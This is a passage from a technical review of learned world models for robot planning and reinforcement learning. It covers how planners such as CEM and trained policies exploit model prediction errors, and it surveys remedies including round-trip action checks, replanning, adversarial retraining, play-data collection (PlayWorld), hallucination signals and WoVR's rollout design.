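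These scores fail because they evaluate the predicted outcome, and the planner has spent 30 iterations making that outcome resemble the goal, which is an ordinary image of the scene. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted final state as close to the training data as a real image is. The error was in predicting that these plans' actions would lead to those states, and a score based only on the final state can't detect it.

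The actions themselves are slightly more informative. On Wall, the share of planned actions outside the range of the training data had an AUROC of 0.63. Clipping every action to that range lowered the adversarial rate on Wall only from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where just 3% of the planned actions were out of range, the rate stayed at 16% and the success rate fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. The plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model predicts incorrectly, which limits on single actions cannot prevent.

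Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the positions stored with the images it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates. It therefore predicted only half the agent's true change in position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out recordings (its validation loss) was normal, as would be expected if those recordings contained the same mismatch.

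Correcting the positions and briefly retraining the model lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised success from 0.39 to 0.82. In a test on 50 problems, the same retraining on the original positions reached a success of only 0.42, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

A lower validation loss doesn't guarantee better plans, even without mislabelled data. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, Tian and colleagues cut LeWM's validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012 by recomputing some normalisation statistics. But the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%, and CEM's success barely changed. *What Should World Models Plan Over?* (2026) uses a more direct measure, dividing the model's error on actions that a planner selected by its error on recorded trajectories. A high ratio suggests that the planner is steering towards the model's mistakes. Calculating the ratio requires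 executing the selected actions, so recordings alone aren't enough.

### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A plan contains both actions and predicted states, so a planner can check whether they are consistent. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) does this with an inverse model, which infers an action from two predicted states. If that action differs from the planned one, the planner penalizes the plan. The paper reports better planning with four world models on six tasks.

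The models that Tian and colleagues studied predict only one state for every five actions, so the individual actions can't always be recovered from the states. For example, an agent moving along a line ends up five units away whether its steps are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 or 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0. For an inverse model given only the start and end states, the best estimate is the average, 1 for each step. The sum of squared differences between that estimate and the second sequence is 8, so a good plan would receive a large penalty. The two states do determine the sum of the steps, which is 5 in both cases.

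The round-trip check therefore compares only the sums. For a plan *u* with five blocks of five actions, let *s*ₜ be the sum of the actions in block *t*, and let *ẑ*ₜ and *ẑ*ₜ₊₁ be the predicted states before and after it. A small network *g*, trained on real pairs of images, estimates the sum from the two states. The mismatch is

*r*(*u*) = (1/5) Σₜ ‖*g*(*ẑ*ₜ, *ẑ*ₜ₊₁) − *s*ₜ‖²,

and the planner minimises

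*D̂*(*u*) + β · [σ(*D̂*) / σ(*r*)] · *r*(*u*)

instead of the predicted cost *D̂*(*u*) alone. Here σ is the standard deviation over the 300 plans in the current iteration. Dividing one by the other puts the two terms on the same scale, and β, which was between 0.25 and 2, sets how much the mismatch counts.

CEM only compares candidate plans for the same problem, so the mismatch penalty only has to raise an adversarial plan's total cost above a good plan's. It doesn't have to identify adversarial plans in absolute terms, which the novelty scores failed to do. To test this, Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from an iteration on Wall. At iteration 10 of ordinary CEM, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two plans carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so by then CEM was selecting mostly on the model's errors. With the penalty, 80% still carried over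 at iteration 20.

When CEM planned with DINO-WM on Wall, the check raised the final plan's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Its network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and the check lengthened planning by 0.2% on Wall and 3.1% on Cube. The next table compares the check with the other remedies Tian and colleagues tried, all with CEM and without replanning.

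| Change | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Twice as many iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Three times as many plans per iteration | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Actions clipped to the recorded range | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Early stopping | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Penalty on disagreement in an ensemble | 0.61 | – |
| Check on single actions, as in *ACID* | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Round-trip check on sums | 0.76 | 0.79 |
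| Model retrained on corrected positions | 0.82 | – |

Early stopping does poorly because the best iteration to stop at varies between problems. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems at some iteration, but at most 56% at any single iteration. The ensemble, a simple form of the uncertainty penalties common in reinforcement learning, consisted of the released predictor and four retrained ones. If the retrained predictors learned from the same mislabelled positions, they would share much of the error, and a penalty on disagreement can't remove an error they all make.

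The check performed almost as well as the model with corrected data, and the difference between 0.76 and 0.82 could be chance. Its main advantage is that it worked without anyone knowing the positions were wrong, since a developer who knew about such an error would fix it.

It doesn't help everywhere. On Reacher it raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41, probably because the actions are joint torques, whose effects don't simply add up. Among the six combinations with a low adversarial rate, it brought no significant gain and lowered success in five. For JEPA-WM on PushT, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and not using the method if the rate is low.

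The network *g* also makes errors, and the planner's search can find those too. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. That is still far better than ordinary CEM's 0.28, but the drop suggests that the check slows the decline on Wall without stopping it. On Cube and TwoRoom, the longer search made little difference.

### Replanning as a partial remedy

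All results in the two tables come from robots that execute a whole plan without replanning. Replanning nearly eliminates the difference on Wall, where CEM reaches 0.88 with its second plan, compared with 0.89 when the check is added.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of replanning, because the standard procedure for Wall stops each search after 10 iterations, just before CEM's plans start to get worse. On Cube, replanning raised CEM's success rate only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%. Even on Wall, the check raised the first plan's success rate from 54% to 66%. Hitting a wall in a simulated room only wastes time, but a robot that drops a part on its first attempt may be unable to try again.

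Frequent replanning can also prolong the search. Boney and colleagues pointed out that planners usually start each new search from the previous solution, so the total number of optimisation steps that contribute to an action grows with each replan. Lutter and colleagues' planner for the humanoid replanned 50 times a second, running only one iteration with 500 candidates each time, and still found the floating plan.

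In a small experiment in *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied the search effort at a single decision. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, a planner using LeWM received 4, 8 or 12 updates at that decision and 8 at every later one. It solved 9, 8 and 7 of 16 cases respectively. Both losses occurred in the same scene, so the totals are weak evidence of how often this happens. In that scene, with one version of the model, the predicted cost fell from 19.7 with 4 updates to 10.3 with 8, but only the plan with 4 updates led to success. The attempt with 8 updates failed even though the planner replanned every five commands. Chen leaves open whether model errors or something else, such as the later decisions, caused this.

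None of these studies counted adversarial plans on a physical robot. The count for CEM on Wall alone required 4,440 executions, 30 for each of the 148 problems, all from exactly the same starting position, which is easy in a simulator but very laborious with a real arm. Planners used on real robots are similar, however. *RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a real Franka arm controlled by CEM with 4,096 candidates per iteration, 15 iterations for the first plan and 10 for each later one, and a new plan after every two actions. The short searches and frequent replanning should limit the effect of adversarial plans, although each iteration considers over ten times as many candidates as in the Wall tests.

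### When more search helps

A planner can fail because it exploits errors in the model or because it doesn't find a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, separated these cases by using tasks with a known solution, usually a stretch of a recorded demonstration. When CEM failed, they computed the predicted cost of the known solution. If it was lower than that of every candidate they had recorded from CEM, the model had scored the solution best, but the search had missed it. Otherwise, the model had scored at least one of those candidates as well as or better than the known solution.

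On PushT, most failures came from the search. In 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM, the model ranked the known solution above everything CEM had tried. This agrees with the low adversarial rates for PushT in Tian and colleagues' test. Quadrupling the number of candidates slightly raised the number of solved episodes, from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM.

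On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the model was at fault. In all 67 of CEM's failures with DINO-WM, at least one of its candidates had a predicted cost no higher than that of the known solution. The way of measuring cost was sound: computed from the images that the simulator really produced, it separated successful from failed plans with an AUROC of 0.94. Computed from the model's predictions, it had an AUROC of 0.54. Quadrupling the search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number of solved tasks went from 45 to 43. (With JEPA-WM it went from 27 to 34, which could be chance.)

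Both patterns can occur on the same task. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT task and the planner fixed while reducing the precision of the numbers stored in DINO-WM's predictor. Model errors caused 22% of the failures at full precision and 91% at 4 bits per number. A longer search that helps with one model therefore may not help with another.

The two studies' apparent disagreement about Wall may come from comparing CEM's plan with different alternatives. Jia and colleagues, who attribute 19 of 25 failures there to the search, compare it with a scripted route through the door, while Tian and colleagues compare it with plans that CEM had found earlier. If the model ranked the scripted route first, a failing plan second and CEM's earlier working plan third, CEM would have lost the working plan because of a model error and also missed the scripted route. In that case a better starting point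 helps, but more iterations don't. When Jia and colleagues started CEM from stretches of recorded demonstrations, it solved 59 of 64 Wall problems instead of 39.

Where the model is unreliable, it may be better not to use it to choose actions at all. For 168 Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 stretches of recorded movement that best matched the current and desired positions of the robot's hand. Executing the average of the 30 solved 127 tasks, while executing the one that the model ranked first solved at most 87. Without the desired hand position, the average solved only 13. Averaging also does badly where the path has to be precise. On Wall, recorded agents pass through the door at different times, and the average of their movements solved 3 of 64 problems.

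### Retraining the model on what the planner finds

The remedies so far leave the world model's errors in place. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, tried to remove the errors that planners exploit. They worked mainly with gradient planners, which need far less computation than CEM but are easier to mislead. On PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a goal in a maze, they tracked the gap between a plan's true and predicted distance from the goal. This gap grew steadily as the gradient planner optimized the plan, but stayed near zero for CEM.

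The natural fix is to show the model what it got wrong. Agrawal and colleagues ran the planner, executed its plans in the simulator, and retrained DINO-WM on the states that really followed. They call this online world modelling. Their other method, adversarial world modelling, needs no simulator. It takes a recorded state *z*, action *a* and next state *z*′, and looks for small changes δ to the state and the action that make the prediction as wrong as possible. Training then minimises this worst-case error,

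max ‖*f*(*z* + δ_z, *a* + δ_a) − *z*′‖²,

where *f* is the world model and the maximum is over all changes up to a fixed size. The table gives the percentage of 50 problems solved, with replanning.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
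| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Retraining on the planner's own states helped only on PointMaze, while adversarial training helped on every task and let the gradient planner match or beat CEM in about a tenth of the time. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from erratic changes in the predicted cost when the actions change slightly, and not necessarily from missing data. Adversarial training teaches the model to predict the same next state for slightly altered inputs. This makes the predicted cost change more smoothly, so a planner finds fewer isolated points where the cost is wrongly low.

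The comparison between the two methods is less decisive than it looks, because the online version might have done better with more rounds of retraining. It made one pass over at most 6,000 planned rollouts, and a planner can find new errors as soon as retraining has removed the old ones. With adversarial training, performance drops if the changes to the visual features are so large that the altered state no longer corresponds to the same scene.

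Agrawal and colleagues also describe CEM as more robust to model error than gradient planning, based on evidence from PointMaze. Tian and colleagues later found that PointMaze was one of two cases in which CEM with DINO-WM lost none of the problems it had solved. On Wall, with the same type of model, CEM lost more than half of the problems it had solved.

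## PlayWorld: policies that exploited a model trained on demonstrations

In March 2026, a team at Princeton University reported model exploitation on a physical robot arm, whereas most of the failures described so far happened in simulators. The team used reinforcement learning to train policies inside two kinds of video world model, one trained on human demonstrations and the other, PlayWorld, on the robot's own unsupervised play. Training in PlayWorld raised the success rate on the real arm by up to 65 percentage points. The demonstration model brought smaller gains, and training in it became unstable, with the success rate on the real arm falling as the policy exploited the model's errors.

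### How demonstrations produce optimism

People who record demonstrations usually succeed at the task. For example, the gripper closes around a carrot and the carrot rises with it. A video model trained on these recordings can often reproduce the frames that followed without using the exact position of the fingers. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) argues that ignoring the commanded action is a rational solution for a model fitted to such data. That model predicts roughly what an expert would have achieved, whatever the robot does.

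A model can have a low error on recorded data and still be wrong about many of a policy's grasps. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 recorded grasps succeed and the model always predicts success. It is wrong about 1% of the recorded grasps. If a policy later misses 40% of its grasps, the model is wrong about 40% of them, because it predicts success for every miss. The policy then gets the same reward for a miss as for a successful grasp, so training does not correct the misses.

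In the Princeton tests, hallucinated success was the most common error of the models trained on human data. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, describe the same error when a grasp is misaligned or mistimed and the object slips, tilts or gets pushed away. They trained a world model on simulated failures, and its reconstructions of real failure videos improved too. Failed contacts taught the model how objects respond to a push, but it also needed examples of successful holding to learn that a gripped object stays in the gripper.

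### Thirty hours of unattended play

The Princeton team collected examples of failures on the real arm. A vision-language model looked at the table and proposed a short task, such as putting the carrot in the bowl. π0.5-DROID, a VLA policy from Physical Intelligence, then attempted it. If an object had left the marked work area, the next instruction was to move it back towards the centre, so nobody had to reset the scene. Automatic safety checks allowed the arm to continue overnight.

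The proposed tasks vary in wording and difficulty. Some, such as flipping a block upside down, are unlike those the policy was trained on. The resulting play contains many missed grasps, slips and collisions, and covers a wider range of scenes than the same amount of recordings of people operating the robot. The team gathered 30 hours of play with three sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy polar bear, two blocks, and a towel.

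The world model predicts three camera views together, one second at a time, from recent frames and the commanded position of the gripper. The team first trained it on DROID, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, and then on the play data. Much of that play shows the arm moving through empty space, so the team sorted the clips into five groups by how far their image features were from those of successful demonstrations. At first, half of the training clips came from the nearest group and 5% from the farthest. By the end, 10% came from the nearest and 25% from the farthest, which gave the rarer contacts more weight once the model had learned the common motions.

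To test the predictions, the team collected 533 clips of robot behaviour, mostly produced by more than 20 policies, and had people sort them into six categories. The world models received each clip's opening frames and the real actions, then generated the remaining frames. The table gives LPIPS, the image-difference measure used earlier for long rollouts, where lower is better. "Human play" means that a person operated the arm freely, without a task.

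| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
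| Robot play, rarer contacts later | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

With six hours of data each, the demonstration and robot-play models predicted successes almost equally well, but the robot-play model's error on missed grasps was 18% lower. Increasing the data from six to 30 hours reduced the error on successes by 13% but on missed grasps by only 3%, so the first six hours supplied most of what the model learned about misses. The staged schedule changed LPIPS very little, although the team calls its advantage substantial and another image measure improved more clearly.

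There are two reasons to be cautious about this test. First, 122 of the 533 clips came from π0.5, the same family of policy that collected the play data. Second, LPIPS compares whole images, but a hallucinated grasp may differ from a real miss only in the few pixels that show the carrot.

A test with complete policies measured success and failure more directly. The team built 18 policies of varying quality, ran each 20 times on the arm and 50 times in each world model, and compared the success rates. For PlayWorld, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.88. Even a perfect world model would score below 1, because 20 trials measure a success rate of 50% with a standard error of 11 points. A high correlation could also occur despite a constant bias, since adding 20 points to every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. However, PlayWorld's predicted mix of failure types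 also broadly matched the real one.

The model trained on human play did worst in this test, often producing blurry video, although it had predicted five of the six kinds of clip better than the model trained on demonstrations. The team suspects that varied training data can make a model worse if it doesn't resemble what the policies do.

### Training a policy inside the two models

For reinforcement learning, the team started from diffusion policies trained on five to ten demonstrations. Such a policy turns random noise *w* into an action *a*, given the current observation *s*:

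*a* = *g*(*s*, *w*).

Normally, *w* comes from a fixed normal distribution. The training method, DSRL, leaves *g* unchanged and trains a small second network to choose *w* from the observation. Different noise leads to different actions, so the small network can steer the policy towards actions that earn more reward. This takes less compute and is more stable than adjusting the many denoising steps inside *g*. It also restricts the robot to actions that the original policy can generate, which should limit how much training can exploit the model's errors.

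Another network, trained on a few demonstrations, estimates the progress *p̂* that an image shows towards completing the task. The reward at each step is the change in progress,

*r*ₜ = *p̂*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *p̂*(*s*ₜ).

The rewards of an episode add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, apart from a slight discount for later steps, so a policy gains little by repeatedly picking up and dropping the carrot. But if the world model hallucinates a successful grasp, the final progress rises as it would for a real one. The team also tried a vision-language model as the judge, but its incorrect judgments often destabilised training.

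The two tasks were removing a carrot from a bowl and folding a towel. After training in PlayWorld, the policy gripped the carrot in a more stable position and the towel more accurately. It also learned to recover from mistakes, for instance by scooping, and performed better from starting positions not used in training.

PlayWorld reports an improvement in real success of "up to 65%", which must mean percentage points rather than a relative gain. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts on the arm, so a difference of 65 points is exactly 13 attempts, while no two whole numbers up to 20 have a ratio that rounds to 1.65. It is less clear whether the improvement is measured from the original policy or from the policy trained in the demonstration model. In the second case, the 65 points would include any drop in success caused by training in the demonstration model.

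That damage occurred when the model didn't predict a failure. The policy then received reward for actions that didn't work, training reinforced them, and real success declined. The two models may also have been trained on different amounts of data, as the team recorded 30 hours of play but only six of demonstrations. The six-hour comparison of predicted clips makes it unlikely that the amount of data is the whole explanation.

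In several runs with the models trained on human data, the policy partly collapsed into actions that scored well in imagination but were poor or even senseless in reality. Many of these policies still worked on the arm. The team's explanation is that some of the false lessons concern situations that only the world model produces, so the real robot never applies them. The useful lessons still carry over. This fits the earlier point that a reversed ranking doesn't necessarily hurt the robot's performance.

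Longer training increased the risk that the policy would exploit the model's errors. Small errors in depth, contact or the arm's response to a command change which actions succeed in the model, and a policy that keeps returning to the same few high-scoring situations comes to depend on those errors. Its score in the model then rises while its real success rate falls, much as CEM's plans got worse on Wall after the eleventh iteration. PlayWorld describes this as a general risk of training in a world model and recommends using real trials to decide when to stop early, or keeping the policy close to the original.

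*Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026) offers evidence for the second recommendation. It uses reinforcement learning inside a latent world model to add a correction to an imitation policy. Training consistently improved the policy when the limit on the correction's size was moderate, but left it worse than the imitation policy when the limit was loose. The model also falsely predicted success when actions were noisy. Adding 8,000 failed attempts at PushT to its training data reduced this error, but the average success rate on that task rose to only 18.5%.

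Random variation in the predicted video also helped the Princeton policies, especially from unfamiliar starting positions. A higher temperature had helped the Doom agent in a similar way.

### Finding the gaps in the data

PlayWorld collects varied data without checking where its model is weak. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) tried to find the weak points first. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, from robot arms to Atari games, and trained a 350-million-parameter video world model on 200 of the tasks. The data include expert play, random actions, deliberately disturbed expert actions and people playing with a keyboard.

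They distinguish three kinds of hallucination. The model may misread the scene from the start, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. It may ignore the action, as a model trained on demonstrations does. Or a rollout may drift into an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang then tested three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. The first decodes the predicted features *ẑ* into an image, encodes that image again and measures the change:

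‖*ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*))‖.

This round trip tends to alter a predicted scene that is unlike anything in the training data. The second signal measures how much the predicted frame is still changing in the later denoising steps, and the third measures how much predictions differ when they start from different random noise. All three are larger when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion.

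The table gives the AUROC of these signals and three simpler measures for detecting tasks on which the model ignored actions or drifted. The model counted as drifting on a task if its rollouts were no closer to the truth than a frozen copy of the last frame.

| Measure | Actions ignored | Rollout drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip change | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Change during denoising | 0.868 | 0.939 |
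| Spread across random starts | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals work well, but the result for drifting is less impressive than it looks, because the amount of motion alone scores 0.927. When almost nothing in a scene moves, it is hard to predict better than a frozen frame does, and the signals are divided by a small amount of motion. Both effects raise the signals whether or not the model has hallucinated.

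These results also don't show that the signals would catch an adversarial plan. The signals separate tasks on recorded behaviour, but the results don't cover plans that a planner has already selected for their good predictions. Tian and colleagues' novelty scores mostly failed on such plans.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is inherently a problem of data coverage. Their most direct evidence comes from changing the data while keeping the model the same. The 20 longest-recorded tasks made up 26% of all frames and the 20 shortest only 0.7%. Further training that sampled every task equally often made the model more sensitive to actions and improved its rollouts, without any new recordings. Yet the number of frames recorded for a task barely predicted hallucination, with an AUROC close to chance. Ten hours of nearly identical behaviour may leave larger gaps than one varied hour, so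 a useful measure of coverage has to account for variety.

They also used the round-trip signal to collect new data. CEM searches the world model for action sequences with a high signal, and the simulator executes the top-ranked one. The search, which normally finds the model's errors by accident, is thus used to find them deliberately, and the recordings provide data on what really happens. On ten tasks that the model had never seen, Hansen and Wang compared this "curiosity" with other ways of collecting 50 trajectories per task. They call these trajectories real, but all of them come from simulators. The rollout column shows how much closer the predicted video was to the truth than a frozen frame, in decibels. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

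| Source of new data | Rollout gain | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Curiosity reached 90% of the expert score. The model scored 0.276 without new data, and curiosity improved on that by a little over half as much as expert data did.

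Data from random actions made the predictions far better but the planning worse. A planner needs accurate predictions near the goal, which random actions seldom reach. However, the planner also starts its search from an imitation policy's suggestion. If that policy also learned from the new recordings, it would have copied random movements or none, so the planning scores may partly measure the imitation policy. The scores come from three attempts per task, with a search of only 32 candidates over three iterations. This gives the planner much less opportunity to exploit the model's errors than the 9,000 candidates that Tian and colleagues used.

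The Princeton team had also considered using the world model's uncertainty to guide its robot, but found this hard to run reliably. The model needs frequent updates as data arrive, each update changes its uncertainty estimates, and an arm that follows these changing estimates is difficult to supervise. Prompting for varied tasks was simpler, but it produced many redundant recordings.

### How much coverage explains

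Other experiments support the idea that varied behaviour makes better training data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared two training sets, each combining the same 200 expert demonstrations with 1,000 episodes, including failures, collected by a policy. The only difference was that one set used an earlier version of the policy. The earlier version's behaviour was more varied, and its data produced the better world model.

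The coverage of the data also matters. In *PlayPolicy* (2026), two policies turned an object in simulation and reached many of the same orientations. One covered 84% of the possible transitions between orientations and the other 55%, even though they imitated held-out commands about equally well. A world model predicts transitions, so judging a dataset by the states it contains can overstate its coverage. On a real robot, increasing the play data from about half an hour to five hours cut the average rotation error after 50 steps from 35.0 to 28.4 degrees, with most of the gain in the first two hours. Assuming that the object doesn't turn gives an error of 38.6 degrees, so the error of the model trained on five hours was only about a quarter lower.

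Some errors have causes other than missing data. On Wall, DINO-WM learned from wrongly stored positions, and more recordings with the same mistake would have reinforced the error. A model can also fail to use what its data contain. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) warns that broad coverage alone doesn't ensure that a video model's internal features represent how actions move the robot. Its remedy adds a second training task, in which a small network must infer the arms' and grippers' movement from those features. Developers remove this network before using the model.

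PlayWorld still hallucinates after training on 30 hours of varied play. The team attributes the remaining errors to mismatches that build up over long rollouts, the fixed length of each predicted step, and differences in how the arm was controlled during play and testing. Only the last is plainly a gap in the data. The theorem on exploitable models also applies regardless of how good the data coverage is, unless that coverage makes the model rank every policy correctly.

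New gaps also open as training changes the policy, and all of PlayWorld's play data came from a single policy. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) addresses this by adding real rollouts of the policy to the world model's training data. It emphasizes near-successes, such as a grasp that narrowly misses, because robot policies produce them often and the model must learn fine spatial detail to tell them from real successes. About 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task were enough to adapt a model already trained on 35,000 simulated examples.

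## WoVR: shorter imagined rollouts and a world model updated during training

WoVR, a training method that Jiang and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, also retrains the world model on the policy's latest attempts. The researchers assume that any video model will hallucinate and try to limit how much training relies on its least reliable predictions. On the simulated LIBERO benchmark, WoVR raised a policy's average success rate from 40.5% to 69.5%. It also helped on two real robot arms, although the team left out the retraining there for efficiency.

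### The training loop and its weak point

The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA policy first trained to imitate a single demonstration of each task. It receives an image and an instruction and outputs a chunk of eight actions. A video model with about 5 billion parameters, adapted from Wan2.2, then generates the next eight frames. A small classifier uses the generated image to estimate the probability that the task is complete. If the probability is at least 0.5, the rollout earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, the policy receives the generated image and chooses the next eight actions, until time runs out.

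Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method widely used to train language models, turns these rewards into changes to the policy. It compares several rollouts that begin from the same situation. If *G* rollouts earn total rewards *R*₁ to *R*_*G*, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_*G*) / *G*.

Training makes actions more likely if they come from rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely otherwise. A limit on each update stops the policy from changing too much at once. A world model can restart from the same situation as often as GRPO needs.

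A false success can enter this loop at two points. The video model can generate a successful grasp that would fail in reality, or the classifier can label an accurate video of a failure as a success. Suppose that two of eight rollouts really succeed. GRPO gives each of them an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25. If a third rollout is wrongly counted as a success, all three get an advantage of 0.625, so GRPO reinforces the false success as strongly as the real ones.

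The damage is greatest on hard tasks. If all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. But if one falsely succeeds, its advantage is 0.875, and it is the only rollout that training reinforces. In the February version of the paper, the starting policy succeeded in 13.7% of attempts on LIBERO's Long suite. If every attempt had that chance of success, about 31% of groups of eight would contain no real success.

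Long rollouts also give the classifier more chances to err, because once it detects a success, the rollout counts as one regardless of later frames. If it had a 1% chance of a false positive after each chunk, and these errors were independent, it would count 47% of failing 512-frame rollouts as successes.

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) had built a similar loop three months earlier in *WMPO*. They trained their video model on the policy's own attempts so that the model could generate failures, and they used it to imagine every rollout from start to finish. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 recorded attempts to learn from, and to 57.6% with 1,280. On a real arm that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53% to 70%, measured over 30 trials.

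WMPO discards groups in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, because GRPO can't learn from them. On a hard task, this filter removes groups that correctly show only failures and keeps those with one false success. Zhu and colleagues relied on an accurate classifier to prevent false successes, but a classifier can't correct a video in which the world model wrongly shows the robot succeeding.

### Three measures against hallucination

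WoVR's video model generates each chunk from the four most recent frames and the first frame of the episode. The first frame is always a real image and gives the model a fixed reference for the background and scene layout, while errors build up in the recent frames. During training, WoVR adds slight noise to the recent frames only, so that the model relies less on fine details that may be wrong when it generates from its own output.

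Tests on the Spatial suite support this design. Removing the first frame raised LPIPS at 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133, and removing the added noise raised it to 0.099. In the less stable versions, objects drifted or disappeared during long rollouts. However, the first frame can't show where an object should be after the robot has moved it, so anchoring to that frame helps preserve the background more than it helps predict the outcome of a grasp.

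A rollout from the start of a task may need hundreds of generated frames before the gripper reaches the object, and by then the generated scene may already be wrong. WoVR therefore also shortens some rollouts by starting them from a recorded moment shortly before the policy tends to fail. Jiang and colleagues call these keyframe-initialised rollouts. The model receives the first frame of the recording and the four frames leading up to the chosen moment, all of them real. To limit the work involved, the team chooses one such moment per task rather than one per recording.

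In the earlier example of compounding errors, with a growth factor of 1.1, starting at step 30 of a 50-step rollout would reduce the final error from about 1,164 times the single-step error to about 57 times.

WoVR also changes how GRPO weights each rollout. It ignores steps after the first detected success, where hallucinations are common, and averages over the steps up to that point. A step in a 40-step rollout therefore counts five times as much as a step in a 200-step one, which gives more influence to the short segments around a grasp. But an early false success also shortens a rollout, which gives the actions in that rollout more influence.

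Finally, WoVR retrains the world model as the policy changes, which the paper calls policy-aligned co-evolution (PACE). For each LIBERO suite of ten tasks, the starting policy makes 1,500 attempts in the simulator, and the first world model learns from these. The policy trains inside that model and then makes another 1,000 attempts in the simulator. WoVR retrains the world model on all 2,500 attempts, and policy training resumes in the new model, which stays fixed from then on.

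### Which measure does the work

Across the four LIBERO suites, the starting policy averaged 40.5%, WMPO 50.9% and WoVR 69.5%. On the Long suite, WMPO did no better than the starting policy, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to unstable video late in the rollouts. In the February version, both scored 13.7% on that suite, while WoVR scored 35.8%. In the same version, running GRPO in the simulator with the same 2,500 attempts per suite averaged only 44.6% across the suites, because each update used nearly a thousand attempts.

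The revised paper removes the measures one at a time on two of the suites. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version | Spatial | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| Fixed world model, 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Fixed world model, 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| Retrained world model, no keyframe starts | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |
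| Full WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |

Most of the improvement, 25.8 of 32.5 points, came without any retraining. Retraining the model on another 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while retraining it on 1,000 attempts by the improved policy added 6.7. Both used the same amount of data, so the five-point difference comes from which policy made the attempts. Keyframe starts added 2.8 points. The team did not train a policy in a model without the first-frame anchor, so the anchor's effect on success is unknown, though its effect on the video is clear.

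How well WoVR works with a fixed world model seems to depend on the training setup. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this version with 200 training steps, and it reached 69.2% on Spatial but only 49.6% on Object.

The training curves show that in the first phase, success inside the world model could keep rising while success in the LIBERO simulator lagged behind. The two agreed more closely after the team retrained the model. Such a gap is a warning sign of exploitation but doesn't prove it, because the policy may still be improving, only less than the model predicts.

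Jiang and colleagues replaced the reward classifier with a vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10. The policy learned faster at first but ended at a similar level, and generating rollouts took about three times as long.

### Results on two robot arms

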